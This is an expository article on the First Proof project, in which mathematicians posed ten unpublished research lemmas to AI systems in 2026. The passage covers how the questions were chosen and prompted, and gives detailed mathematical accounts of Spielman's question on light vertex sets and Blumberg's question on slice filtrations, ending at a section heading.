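# The ten First Proof problems and the research they came from

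## Who set the ten problems, how they were chosen and which fields they cover

The First Proof project tests whether AI systems can prove statements from current mathematical research. These systems are built around large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own unpublished work. They already had a proof for each one, kept the proofs secret for about a week, and invited anyone with an AI system to try the questions. AI systems solved some of the ten. By June 2026 the organisers had run a second round with new questions and announced a third for August to October.

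Most of the questions are lemmas, results that mathematicians prove as steps towards a larger theorem. Each comes from research that began before anyone considered giving the question to an AI system. One of the lemmas goes back to work from 2015.

### From the first meeting to the published answers

Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford and Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin conceived the project and then brought in Lauren Williams of Harvard and Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, in Berkeley, hosted the organising meeting in early December 2025. Seven more mathematicians signed the resulting paper: Andrew Blumberg, Martin Hairer, Joe Kileel, Tamara Kolda, Paul Nelson, Daniel Spielman and Shmuel Weinberger. The group took no funding to design or run the project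 apart from the institute's support for the meeting, and none of the eleven worked for or advised an AI company during the project.

That independence was part of the aim. Spielman complained to Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI*, that people at the companies that make the models write almost all the papers about using them, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement". Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) also object, in *First Proof*, that most mathematical benchmarks (standard question sets with a scoring rule) consist of contest problems, which look little like research. FrontierMath, a harder benchmark that OpenAI funded, requires a number or a formula as the final answer so that a computer can mark it, and its makers keep nearly all the questions private. IMProofBench requires proofs, but its questions are also private.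 The makers of RealMath gather questions automatically from new papers and publish them, but these also require short answers that a computer can check. The First Proof group wanted public questions that required full proofs, which means that a human expert has to read every attempt and nobody can use the questions a second time.

Over a few weeks the authors tried about twenty candidate questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro, moving to GPT-5.2 Pro once it came out. They tried more than they needed to find the boundary between questions the models could and could not solve. On 5 February 2026 they submitted the paper to the preprint server arXiv (the title page is dated 6 February) and put their answers on the project's website in encrypted form, which fixed the answers in advance without revealing them. They released the key on 13 February. In March they posted a second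 version of the paper with all ten solutions, identical to the encrypted ones, and a comment from each contributor on the best AI attempts.

The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the stage at which the dough rises as one batch before the baker divides it into loaves. The authors meant this batch as a preliminary effort and declined to call it a benchmark because ten questions are too few, they had no marking scheme, and a question may have several very different correct proofs. Anyone could take part, systems could search the internet freely, and the authors asked participants to share complete transcripts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the February round as an informal experiment in which the authors neither enforced rules nor graded the solutions. Nobody verified that a system had worked without human help.

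### How the organisers chose the ten

A candidate question had to meet four conditions:

1. Trying it on an AI system had not turned up an earlier answer that the authors did not know about.
2. One page was enough to state it so that the system "understood" it, meaning that the system could reformulate the question before starting on an answer.
3. The people behind the question agreed to release a human proof of the right length at the right time.
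4. No member of the team contributed more than one problem.

The organisers did not select problems for their difficulty to AI or keep only those the models had failed to solve. Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the models solved two of the final ten in the organisers' own tests, so the set is not a list of things AI could not do in early 2026.

The first condition screens out only answers that the authors had not known about, so an answer they knew about could pass. A sketch of the answer to question 1 was already online.

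That condition is meant to prevent contamination, which occurs when an answer, or most of one, is in material that an AI system was trained on or can look up. Testing the candidate problems on commercial systems before publication also carried a small risk, because it put the text of the questions on company servers. The authors switched off the setting that lets the companies train on a user's conversations, but as they read the terms, Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for thirty, with exceptions that could extend these periods. The authors tried throughout to keep the answers private.

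Each proof also had to fit in roughly five pages, a limit that Abouzaid and colleagues attributed to the technical limitations of the AI systems then open to the public. As a result, many of the questions are too small to publish on their own. The organisers chose lemmas because they judged the main theorems of the larger works to be beyond the systems, while a lemma could be short and still be a step that somebody needed. Finding such steps takes considerable effort, and they estimate that a typical mathematician creates and settles only a few suitable questions a year. Kolda estimates that solving one would normally take at least a graduate student with specialised knowledge.

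A lemma of this kind tests only the ability to prove a statement that somebody has already made precise. The Harvard Gazette (2026) divides mathematical research into three phases: finding a good question, developing a framework for attacking it, and solving it. First Proof covers the third. The authors give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Grigori Perelman could solve it only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics for how such objects change. A test built from lemmas begins after that kind of work is done. The authors chose the third phase because it is the best-specified and most measurable part of research, but they say the other parts need testing too. In their June 2026 paper on the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues still had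 no concrete proposal for how to do that.

The ten people who chose the questions describe them as a sample from "the true distribution of questions that mathematicians are currently working on", which is too strong a claim. The questions are real ones, which sets them apart from contest problems. But they were handpicked, and Spielman's had gone unused for about a decade. The limits on the length of both proofs and statements also excluded questions that need forty pages of argument or three pages of definitions.

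### The two prompts

On 4 and 5 February, just before publication, the organisers gave the chosen questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They used two prompts with mostly the same wording. In both, they told the system that the question was research-level and had an answer. They asked for its best effort at a complete solution, written in LaTeX (a typesetting language used by mathematicians) and meeting the standards of rigour and scholarship of the published literature.

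The two prompts differ on whether the system should search the internet. In the first, the organisers warned that the answer "might not appear on the internet" but left the system free to search. In the second, which they labelled "Internet Discouraged", they dropped the warning and told the system to reason its way to the answer without web search. This matters because AI systems had become very good at searching the literature and at translating a question from one form into another, so a correct answer may show skill at finding a proof more than at inventing one. The second prompt only partly addresses this, since a system that does not search can still draw on what it learned in training.

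The organisers sent no follow-up messages, although they expected that doing so would have produced better answers. Their results are best read as a lower bound on what the two systems could do with an expert prompting them. The prompts did make the task easier in one way, by telling the systems that the question had an answer, which a working mathematician seldom knows in advance.

### Ten questions from eleven authors

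The First Proof paper has eleven authors and ten questions, each contributed by a different author. Rachel Ward, who started the project with Abouzaid and helped lead it, is the only one who did not contribute a question. Howlett writes that all eleven contributed problems, which is slightly inaccurate. Seven of the ten proofs are joint work, involving eleven mathematicians in all who did not sign the paper.

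Abouzaid and colleagues list nine fields without matching them to questions, but most of the matches are easy to make. Hairer's question 1 is about a probability measure from quantum field theory and belongs to stochastic analysis, the calculus of randomly fluctuating quantities. Nelson's question 2 belongs to representation theory, the study of groups (systems of symmetries) by having their members act as matrices. In question 3, Williams asks for a Markov chain whose long-run frequencies are given by certain polynomials. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. The question fits algebraic combinatorics, where polynomials are typically explained through arrangements and counting.

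Blumberg's question 5 is in algebraic topology, which attaches algebraic objects to shapes to tell them apart. Spielman's question 6 is in spectral graph theory, which studies graphs, or networks of points and connections, using the matrices that describe them. Weinberger's question 7 is about lattices in Lie groups. A Lie group is a continuous family of symmetries, such as all the rotations of space, and a lattice is a set of separate members spread through it, as the points with whole-number coordinates are spread through the plane. Abouzaid's question 8 is in symplectic geometry, which grew out of the positions and momenta of classical mechanics. Kileel's question 9 is in tensor analysis and concerns arrays of numbers that arise when several cameras view one scene. Kolda's question 10 is in numerical linear algebra and concerns solving a large system of equations quickly.

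Srivastava's question 4, which has no obvious place in the list, concerns a rule for combining two polynomials of the same degree and an inequality about how close together the roots of the result can be.

| Question | Contributor | Co-workers on the proof | Field | Contributor's answer | Larger work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Martin Hairer | Jacopo Peroni | Stochastic analysis | No | Paper in preparation with Peroni |
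| 2 | Paul Nelson | None | Representation theory | Yes | Forthcoming paper with Subhajit Jana |
| 3 | Lauren Williams | Houcine Ben Dali | Algebraic combinatorics | Yes, with an explicit Markov chain | Paper with Ben Dali, out as a preprint since February 2026 |
| 4 | Nikhil Srivastava | Jorge Garza Vargas, Zack Stier | Polynomials (not among the nine) | Yes | None named |
| 5 | Andrew Blumberg | Michael Hill, Tyler Lawson | Algebraic topology | A definition and an exact criterion | Paper with Hill and Lawson |
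| 6 | Daniel Spielman | None | Spectral graph theory | Yes, with the constant 1/42 | 2015 paper with Yin Tat Lee and Richard Peng, who with Spielman left the lemma out |
| 7 | Shmuel Weinberger | Sylvain Cappell, M. Yan | Lattices in Lie groups | No | None named |
| 8 | Mohammed Abouzaid | None | Symplectic geometry | Yes | Planned paper on surfaces and higher-dimensional shapes with flat faces |
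| 9 | Joe Kileel | D. Miao, G. Lerman | Tensor analysis | Yes, with explicit equations | None named; extends a 2024 theorem by the same three |
| 10 | Tamara Kolda | Johannes Brust | Numerical linear algebra | A method and its running cost | Work with Brust on fitting tensor models |

Eight of the questions have a yes-or-no form, and the contributor's answer is yes for six of them. An answer without a proof did not count. Questions 5 and 10 are open-ended. In question 5, Blumberg asked for a definition and an accompanying theorem. In question 10, Kolda asked for an algorithm and an explanation of why it works and how much computation it takes, so two good answers could be quite different algorithms.

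### Notions that several of the problems share

A symmetric matrix M, one whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal, is **positive semidefinite** if x·Mx is not negative for any vector x. For example, if M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and x = (a, b), then x·Mx = a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)², which is never negative. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is not positive semidefinite because x·Mx = 2ab, which is −2 when a = 1 and b = −1.

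Eigenvalues give another way to check this. An eigenvalue of M is a number λ such that Mx = λx for some nonzero vector x, and a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when none of its eigenvalues is negative. The first matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and the second has eigenvalues 1 and −1.

Positive semidefiniteness gives a way to compare matrices, somewhat as one compares numbers. A counts as at most B if B − A is positive semidefinite. Spielman's question 6 involves such a comparison between the scaled-down matrix of a whole graph and the matrix of a part of it. The first example above is the matrix of a graph with two points and one connection. The proof for question 4 uses positive semidefiniteness to express convexity through matrices of second derivatives. In question 10, one of the matrices in the system to be solved is assumed to be positive semidefinite.

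A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a matrix is a tensor with two indices. Flattening a tensor means rewriting it as a matrix, with one index for the rows and all the others combined for the columns. Kolda calls the result an unfolding.

Suppose T has three indices, each running over 1 and 2, and its entries are products, T_ijk = a_i b_j c_k, with a = (1, 2), b = (1, 3) and c = (1, 5). Flattening along the first index gives a matrix with two rows and four columns:

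- first row: 1, 5, 3, 15
- second row: 2, 10, 6, 30

The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has rank 1. The rank is the number of rows left after discarding those that are combinations of the others. Eight unrelated numbers would not normally give a matrix of rank 1, so the flattening shows that T has a simple structure.

Low rank can be tested with equations. A matrix has rank at most r exactly when all its minors of size r + 1 are zero. A minor is the determinant of a square block formed by picking some rows and the same number of columns. In the example, the first two columns give 1 × 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, and every other pair of columns also gives zero. Kileel's answer to question 9 uses the same test with minors of size five, which detect rank at most four. In question 10, Kolda flattens a tensor with missing entries so that ordinary linear algebra applies to it.

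**Manifolds.** A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each of its points. A circle looks like a straight line from close up, and the surface of a ball looks like a plane. A figure eight is not a manifold, because its crossing point doesn't look like part of a single line, however close the view. A manifold is closed if it is compact and has no boundary. For shapes in ordinary space, compact means that the shape has limited extent and includes all its limit points. The surface of a ball is closed. An infinite plane is not closed, because its extent is unlimited, and neither is a disc with its rim, because the rim is a boundary.

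Hairer's question 1 is set on a closed manifold, the three-dimensional torus, which one can picture as a cube where anything that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite face. Weinberger's question 7 is whether certain groups can arise from closed manifolds of a particular kind. Abouzaid's question 8 is about when one can smooth a surface with edges and corners, like that of a cube, while respecting an extra geometric condition. One can flatten the neighbourhood of a cube's corner by continuous bending, so the cube's surface is a manifold, but it is not smooth along its edges or at its corners.

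The problems are ordered by the date of the published work each extends, earliest first. Spielman's question 6 comes first because the lemma grew out of the 2015 paper. Williams's question 3, which builds on papers from 2025, comes ninth. Abouzaid's question 8 extends no published work, so it comes last.

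## Question 6: large sets of vertices with few connections among them (Daniel Spielman)

Daniel Spielman, a computer scientist at Yale, asked whether every graph contains a large set of vertices with almost no connections to one another. Vertices are the points of a graph, and edges are the connections between pairs of them. The answer is yes, under a definition of "almost no connections" that comes from spectral graph theory.

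### The Laplacian of a graph

Question 6 uses the graph's Laplacian, L, a matrix with one row and one column for each vertex. The diagonal entry for a vertex is the number of edges at that vertex. The entry for two different vertices is −1 if an edge joins them and 0 otherwise. For example, the Laplacian of a path through three vertices has rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

If we assign a number x_s to each vertex s, then x·Lx is the sum of (x_s − x_t)² over all edges (s,t). For the path it is (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)². This sum, the quadratic form of L, measures how much the numbers change across edges. It is never negative, so L is positive semidefinite. If x is 1 on a group of vertices and 0 elsewhere, x·Lx counts the edges that leave the group. In a weighted graph, each edge has a weight w(s,t) that multiplies that edge's term in the sum. Spielman asked the question for unweighted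 graphs but proved the answer for weighted ones too.

### What makes a set ε-light

For a set S of vertices in a graph with Laplacian L, let L_S be the Laplacian of the graph that keeps only the edges with both ends in S. Spielman calls S ε-light if εL − L_S is positive semidefinite. This means that for every vector x, the edges inside S contribute x·L_Sx, at most a fraction ε of the total x·Lx. Question 6 is whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every graph on n vertices has, for every ε between 0 and 1, an ε-light set of at least cεn vertices.

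The definition relaxes that of an independent set, which is a set of vertices with no edges among them. L_S is zero for such a set, so the independent sets are exactly the 0-light sets. Some graphs have no large independent set. In a complete graph, where an edge joins every pair of vertices, the largest has one vertex. A light set may contain edges if they matter little to the graph as a whole. Spielman might have called the property "spectral independence", but that term already had another meaning.

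Lightness is a stronger condition than having few edges inside S. Setting x to 1 at one vertex of S and 0 everywhere else shows that at most a fraction ε of that vertex's edges can lead to other members of S. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose two stars, each with a centre and 100 outer vertices, are joined by an edge between their centres, and S consists of the two centres. Each centre has only one of its 101 edges inside S. But that edge is the only link between the stars, so if x is 1 on the first star and 0 on the second, x changes only across that edge. Both sums then equal 1, so S is not ε-light for any ε below 1.

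**Complete graphs.** In the complete graph on n vertices, a set S of k ≥ 2 vertices is ε-light exactly when k ≤ εn. To see that this condition is necessary, take a nonzero x that is zero outside S and whose entries add up to zero. Then x·L_Sx is k times the sum of the squares of the entries, and x·Lx is n times the same sum. To see that it is sufficient, take any x. Then x·L_Sx is k times the sum of squared deviations of the entries on S from their average, and x·Lx is n times the corresponding sum for the whole graph. The sum for the whole graph is at least as large as the sum for S. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the largest light sets have 100 vertices. This is why the question asks for cεn vertices rather than a fraction of n that doesn't depend on ε.

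**Disjoint edges.** Now let the graph consist of n/2 separate edges. If S contains both ends of an edge, the vector x that is 1 at one end, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere makes both quadratic forms equal 4, so S is not ε-light for any ε below 1. A light set can therefore contain at most one end of each edge, so it has at most n/2 vertices. Since ε can be arbitrarily close to 1, c cannot exceed 1/2. Wolz and Althöfer wrote out this argument in *On the Stability Constant for ε-light Vertex Subsets* (2026), five days after the questions appeared.

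### The solvers that led to the lemma

Spielman proved the lemma while working on *Sparsified Cholesky Solvers for SDD linear systems* (Lee, Peng and Spielman, 2015). The paper is about solving Lx = b quickly when L is the Laplacian of a large graph or a closely related matrix. Such systems arise in computing maximum flows through networks, machine learning from partly labelled data, and solving certain differential equations.

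Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school, removes one unknown at a time. For a Laplacian, this means removing a vertex and putting edges between all its neighbours. A graph with few edges can quickly gain many, and each later step then takes more computation. Cholesky factorisation is the version of elimination for symmetric matrices, and it has the same problem.

Lee and colleagues deal with this by sparsifying, or replacing the crowded graph with one that has far fewer edges and nearly the same quadratic form. Joshua Batson, Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava proved in 2009 that this is always possible. According to the summary of their result in *Better Sparsifiers for Directed Eulerian Graphs*, by Sachdeva, Thudi and Zhao, a number of edges proportional to n/ε² is enough for an approximation within a factor of 1 + ε. But each replacement adds some error, so it is better to remove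 many vertices before each one.

Removing a set F of vertices at once requires solving a smaller system, whose matrix consists of the rows and columns of L that belong to F. If F is independent, that matrix is diagonal and the system is trivial to solve. But the independent sets known to exist in a sparse graph are so small that the method would need many rounds, and the accumulated error could become too big.

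So the solver uses a set F that is nearly independent in a weaker sense than lightness. For a parameter α, each vertex of F must have a diagonal entry in L at least 1 + α times the total weight of its edges to the rest of F. To find such a set, the solver picks n/(4(1 + α)) vertices at random and discards those that fail the condition. With probability at least 1/2, at least half of the chosen vertices survive, and if fewer do, the solver tries again. With α = 4, this removes at least a fortieth of the vertices in each round, so the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with n. The condition also makes the matrix for F close to diagonal, so the first few terms of a power series approximate its inverse well.

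The resulting solver runs in time proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the matrix times a factor that depends on the required accuracy. Building it takes longer than using it, so Lee and colleagues also give faster ways to build solvers that are almost as good.

A light set could be used in place of F. By the one-vertex test above, an ε-light set satisfies the solver's condition with 1 + α = 1/ε. One can also safely delete the edges inside a light set S, which is not always true of F. Deleting them changes L to L − L_S, which lies between (1 − ε)L and L, and makes S independent. In the two-star example, the centres satisfy the solver's condition, but deleting the edge between them would cut the graph in two.

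But light sets offer no advantage for the main results. At α = 4 the random method finds n/40 vertices, while Spielman's lemma guarantees only n/210. Deletion alone would not give a good solver either. Each round would remove about a fraction ε/42 of the vertices and add an error of about ε, so the errors would total roughly 42 ln n by the time only a few vertices remained. In the solutions that Abouzaid and colleagues published, Spielman says that the lemma gave interesting variants of some results but that the main results did not need it, so the three left it out.

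*Sparsified Cholesky and Multigrid Solvers for Connection Laplacians* (Kyng, Lee and colleagues, 2015) grew out of this paper but does not include the lemma. It extends the method to matrices in which each vertex has a vector instead of a number and each edge has a unitary matrix, which is a kind of rotation. Such matrices arise in reconstructing molecules from electron microscope images. Earlier fast solvers depended on special spanning trees that have no counterpart in this setting, but sparsification still works. Kyng and colleagues again remove "a large set that is almost independent", which they again find by random choice.

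### How Spielman proves it

Spielman's constant is 1/42. One vertex is always a light set, so the result is nontrivial only when εn is greater than 42. The proof starts with a single vertex in S and adds the others one at a time.

Spielman first rescales L_S. L has no inverse, because it sends any vector with equal entries to zero, but it has a pseudo-inverse, which inverts it on the directions orthogonal to those vectors. He multiplies L_S on both sides by the square root of this pseudo-inverse to get L̃_S. The same operation turns L into the identity on those directions, so S is ε-light exactly when no eigenvalue of L̃_S is greater than ε. Spielman tracks two quantities to keep these eigenvalues small as S grows.

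**Leverage scores.** We can treat the graph as an electrical network in which each edge is a wire with conductance w(s,t). The leverage score of an edge is its weight times the effective resistance between its ends. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how hard the edge would be to replace. The edge between the two stars has score 1 because there is no other route between its ends. In a complete graph on n vertices, every edge has score 2/n. The scores in any graph on n vertices add up to at most n − 1. Spielman writes ℓ(S) for the total score of the edges leaving S and keeps it at or below 4 times the number of vertices in S.

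**The barrier.** Batson, Spielman and Srivastava's proof about sparsifiers used a barrier function, which gives early warning that eigenvalues are approaching a limit u. Spielman adapts it by counting only the σ largest eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_σ of L̃_S:

Φ(S) = 1/(u − λ₁) + … + 1/(u − λ_σ)

With u = 0.5, an eigenvalue of 0 contributes 2 to the sum and an eigenvalue of 0.49 contributes 100. A bound on the sum therefore keeps every eigenvalue away from u and limits how many can be close to it.

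The construction sets σ to εn/42, rounded down, and the first limit to u = ε/2. Each time a vertex joins S, the limit rises by δ = 21/n, and the barrier must stay at or below n/21. After σ additions, the limit has risen by at most ε/2, so it is at most ε. All the eigenvalues are still below the limit, so S is ε-light. S has σ + 1 vertices, which is more than εn/42.

When n = 4,200 and ε = 0.1, σ is 10, and the limit starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.005 at each of ten steps, ending at 0.1. The barrier starts at 10/0.05 = 200, which is exactly the permitted n/21. The result is a light set of 11 vertices. The largest light sets in a complete graph of that size have 420 vertices, so a particular graph can have far larger light sets than the guarantee provides.

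It remains to show that a suitable next vertex always exists. Spielman does this by counting the vertices that would break each rule.

1. Adding a vertex t raises ℓ(S) by at most the total leverage of the edges from t to other vertices outside S. Summed over all t outside S, these totals count each edge among the outside vertices twice, so they come to less than twice the number of outside vertices. Fewer than half of those vertices can therefore have a total above 4.
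2. For the barrier, each t outside S has a nonnegative score U(S,t). If the score is below 1, then t can join S, with the limit rising by δ, without any increase in the barrier. These scores add up to at most 5/δ + 5n/21, which is 10n/21. So at most about 0.476n vertices have a score of 1 or more. At least 41n/42 vertices are outside S, and half of that is about 0.488n, so again fewer than half fail.

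Since fewer than half of the outside vertices fail each test, at least one passes both.

The score U(S,t) has two terms. The first is Tr_σ(M⁻²B) divided by the amount the barrier falls when the limit rises and S stays the same, and the second is Tr_σ(M⁻¹B). Here B is the rescaled Laplacian of the edges between t and S, M is (u + δ)I − L̃_S, I is the identity matrix, and Tr_σ is the sum of the σ largest eigenvalues. The rule that a score below 1 is safe comes from the sparsifier proof, by way of a lemma in *Sparse Sums of Positive Semidefinite Matrices* (2011) by Marcel de Carli Silva, Nicholas Harvey and Cristiane Sato.

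The factor 5 in the second count is 4 + 1. The 1 arises because the rescaled Laplacian of all the edges leaving S together is no larger than the identity. The 4 comes from the bound on ℓ(S), which controls the directions that the edges inside S do not affect. The proof needs leverage scores here. A barrier that counted every eigenvalue would not need them, but it would start at about 2n/ε instead of n/21, and the second count would fail.

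The published proof has one small slip. It allows any vertex to be chosen first, but the rule on leverage must hold from the start, so the first vertex needs a total leverage of at most 4. The centre of a star with more than four outer vertices exceeds this limit. The slip is easy to fix, because applying the first count to the whole graph shows that more than half of all vertices are within the limit.

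### AI attempts and better constants

Neither system found a proof in the organisers' tests. Gemini's claimed proof began with some correct statements but was very vague about how to finish, and Spielman thought the approach was unlikely to lead to a correct proof. ChatGPT answered that it could not settle the question, but it correctly proved that c can be at most 1/2.

Improvements to the constant began within days of the release of Spielman's proof. *Light Sets of Vertices with an Improved Universal Constant* (2026), a note dated 16 February that names ChatGPT 5.2 as its author, raises c from 1/42 to 5/206 by changing only the numbers in the proof. The same change works for any c below 1/41, but fails from 1/41 upward because the second count no longer gives fewer than half. The note also makes the slip about the first vertex slightly worse by giving the leverage of a single vertex as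 zero.

A different proof, probably the one OpenAI submitted, leads to a better constant. It first gave 1/256, and *Milking the pages 31–34 proof for First Proof Q6* (2026) raised this to 1/20 two days after the ChatGPT note. The proof builds many sets at once by colouring vertices. At each step it chooses an uncoloured vertex and a colour for it, and a barrier on all the eigenvalues limits the combined effect of the edges whose ends have the same colour. The full barrier starts at a value proportional to n/ε, which was too large for Spielman's construction. Here the number of colours is proportional to 1/ε, so the number of possible choices at each step is also proportional to n/ε, and the average effect of a choice is small enough for the barrier to allow. The proof needs no leverage scores. At the end every colour class is ε-light, and the largest has enough vertices.

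*Milking the pp. 31–34 proof for Question 6* uses a better choice of numbers to get c = 151/2000 = 0.0755 for graphs with at least six vertices. In smaller graphs a single vertex is enough. The improved proof colours 46% of the vertices, and for large graphs and small ε its argument gives about 0.088. The 0.0755 is lower because it allows for rounding the number of colours up to a whole number.

This leaves a wide gap below the upper bound of 1/2. Wolz and Althöfer report experimental evidence that 1/2 is the true value and propose a way to prove it. They split each edge equally between its two ends and add up the shares of the vertices in S. The total is at least L_S, so a bound on it would also bound L_S. They conjecture that for every p between 0 and 1, some set of at least pn vertices has a total of at most 2pL. The graph of disjoint edges is a counterexample. The total for any nonempty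 set there includes at least half of some edge, so the bound fails when p is below 1/4. This rules out their proposed proof, but c = 1/2 may still be correct.

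## Question 5: measuring the connectivity of spectra with a group action (Andrew Blumberg)

The slice filtration is a way of sorting certain objects from topology when a finite group acts on them. Andrew Blumberg, a topologist at Columbia University, asked for a definition of a version that depends on a choice of permitted operations, and for a theorem that gives a practical test for where an object falls in that version. He found both with Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson by generalising a theorem that Hill and Carolyn Yarnall had posted in 2017.

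### Spectra and their connectivity

Topologists study a shape partly through its homotopy groups. The group π_k records the different ways of mapping a k-dimensional sphere into the shape, where two maps count as the same if one can be continuously deformed into the other. These groups are hard to compute, even when the shape is a sphere. They become more regular under suspension, an operation that raises a shape's dimension by one, so that the k-sphere S^k becomes S^(k+1).

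Stable homotopy theory keeps only the information that survives any number of suspensions. Its objects are called spectra (unrelated to the eigenvalues in question 6). Every suspension of a spectrum can be undone, so a spectrum has a homotopy group π_k for every integer k, including negative k.

A spectrum is n-connective if π_i is zero for every i below n, and it is called connective if this holds for n = 0. Blumberg and his co-workers use "connectivity" to mean the largest n for which a spectrum is n-connective. For example, the sphere S^k has connectivity k.

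### Adding a group of symmetries

Now suppose a finite group G acts on the spectra. The simplest examples of these G-spectra come from representations, which are vector spaces on which G acts linearly. Adding a point at infinity to a representation V gives a sphere, S^V, on which G also acts. The regular representation ρ has one coordinate for each element of G, and G permutes the coordinates. For C₂, the group with two elements, ρ is a plane, and the non-trivial element reflects it across the diagonal by swapping the two coordinates. So S^ρ is a two-dimensional sphere, and C₂ fixes the diagonal and the point at infinity, which together form a circle.

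Geometric fixed points extend this idea from spaces to spectra. For each subgroup H of G, they turn a G-spectrum E into an ordinary spectrum Φ^H(E). If E is S^V, then Φ^H(E) is the sphere formed from the vectors in V that H fixes. In the C₂ example, the trivial subgroup gives S² and the whole group gives S¹.

A G-spectrum therefore has a separate connectivity for each subgroup. A slice filtration combines these numbers into one, and the choice of filtration determines how much weight each subgroup gets.

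### From the Kervaire invariant to a test for slice connectivity

The slice filtration became prominent through a problem about manifolds. The Kervaire invariant is a number, 0 or 1, attached to certain smooth manifolds with extra directional data called a framing. If it is 1, cutting and regluing the manifold in ways that respect the framing cannot turn it into a sphere, even up to homotopy. William Browder showed that the value 1 can occur only in dimensions 2 less than a power of 2. In *On the non-existence of elements of Kervaire invariant one* (2009), Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel proved that the value 1 never occurs above dimension 126.

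Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel constructed a cohomology theory Ω, which has a group Ω^i for each integer i. A manifold of Kervaire invariant one in dimension 2^(j+1) − 2, with j greater than 2, would give a nonzero element of Ω^i for i = 2 − 2^(j+1). The groups repeat every 256 degrees, so when j is at least 7, this group is the same as Ω^2. But Ω^1, Ω^2 and Ω^3 are all zero, so no such manifold exists when j is at least 7.

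The slice filtration supplied those zeros. It is modelled on the Postnikov tower, which splits an ordinary spectrum one homotopy group at a time. An n-connective spectrum can be built from spheres of dimension n or more. For G-spectra, Hill and colleagues replaced these spheres with slice cells. Each slice cell is made from a subgroup H and the sphere of k copies of H's regular representation. It contains one copy of this sphere for each coset of H, and G permutes these spheres. The cell has dimension k|H|, where |H| is the number of elements of H. A G-spectrum is slice n-connective if it can be built from slice cells of dimension n or more.

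Dan Dugger had introduced such a filtration for C₂ to study a version of K-theory due to Michael Atiyah, as Wilson (2017) recounts in *On categories of slices*. The original filtration for general groups also included cells with the dimension lowered by one. Blumberg's question builds on John Ullman's "regular" version, which leaves them out. The regular version is still in use, and *Klein four slices of the representation suspensions of H𝔽₂* (2026) applies it to a group with four elements.

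The filtration was hard to use at first. Hill (2011), in *The Equivariant Slice Filtration*, wrote that he and his co-authors had been lucky, since the filtration remained mysterious for many spectra other than the ones they needed. To show that a spectrum was slice n-connective, mathematicians had to build it from cells or prove that every map from it into a certain large class of spectra was trivial.

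*A new formulation of the equivariant slice filtration with applications to Cₚ-slices* (Hill and Yarnall, 2017) gives a much easier test. A G-spectrum E is slice n-connective exactly when |H| times the connectivity of Φ^H(E) is at least n for every subgroup H. For the sphere of the regular representation, Φ^H has dimension |G|/|H|, so the product is |G| for every subgroup. Blumberg and Lawson read early drafts of the paper.

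### What an N∞ operad records

The version in question 5 depends on an N∞ operad. An operad is a collection of operations with several inputs, together with rules for composing them. N∞ operads describe multiplications on spectra that are commutative up to deformation. They are all equivalent when there is no group, so there is only one notion of a commutative ring spectrum, but when a group acts they can differ in the norms they provide.

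The norm from a subgroup K to a larger subgroup H is a twisted product. It takes a spectrum on which K acts, multiplies together one copy for each coset of K in H, and lets H permute the factors. Some ring spectra have all possible norms and others have only a few. Hill and Hopkins had found that localisation, a standard way to discard part of a spectrum, can destroy norms. This led Blumberg and Hill to define N∞ operads in *Operadic multiplications in equivariant spectra, norms, and transfers* (2013). These operads describe the cases between having no non-trivial norms and having them all.

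A transfer system records the same information without the topology. It is a set of arrows between subgroups of G, where K → H means that the operad provides the norm from K to H. The arrows obey these rules:

- Every subgroup has an arrow to itself, and arrows compose: if J → K and K → H, then J → H.
- An arrow K → H requires K to be contained in H.
- Conjugating both ends of an arrow by an element of G gives another arrow.
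- Arrows restrict: if K → H and J is a subgroup of H, then K ∩ J → J.

The trivial system has only the arrows from each subgroup to itself. The complete system has an arrow for every inclusion, and every other system is called incomplete. Blumberg and Hill proved that the system of arrows determines an N∞ operad up to equivalence. They conjectured that every system obeying the rules comes from an operad. Mathematicians have since proved the conjecture, and *A higher Mackey functor description of algebras over an N∞-operad* (2024) treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

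### The filtration adapted to a transfer system

Let O be a transfer system. A finite set T on which H acts splits into orbits, each of the form H/K for some subgroup K, and T is admissible if K → H in O for every orbit. The set T also gives a representation of H with one coordinate for each element of T. H permutes these coordinates, and the representation gives a sphere S^T of dimension |T|. This sphere is the smash product of copies of S¹ indexed by T, so when T is admissible, the operad's norms build it from S¹.

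Blumberg, Hill and Lawson use these spheres as building blocks. In their published solution, Abouzaid and colleagues start with S^T, induced from H up to G, for every subgroup H and every admissible H-set T with at least n elements. They call a G-spectrum O-slice n-connective if it belongs to the smallest class that contains all of these induced spheres and is closed under gluing and a few related operations.

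This definition gives the expected filtration at both extremes. In the trivial system, H must fix every element of an admissible set, so the building blocks come from ordinary spheres and the result is the Postnikov filtration. In the complete system, every finite set is admissible, and the result is the regular slice filtration. Hill and Yarnall had already mentioned intermediate filtrations that allow only certain regular representations. Permutation representations are more flexible, because an orbit H/K can be admissible even when there is no arrow from the trivial subgroup to H.

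### The theorem and the function χ

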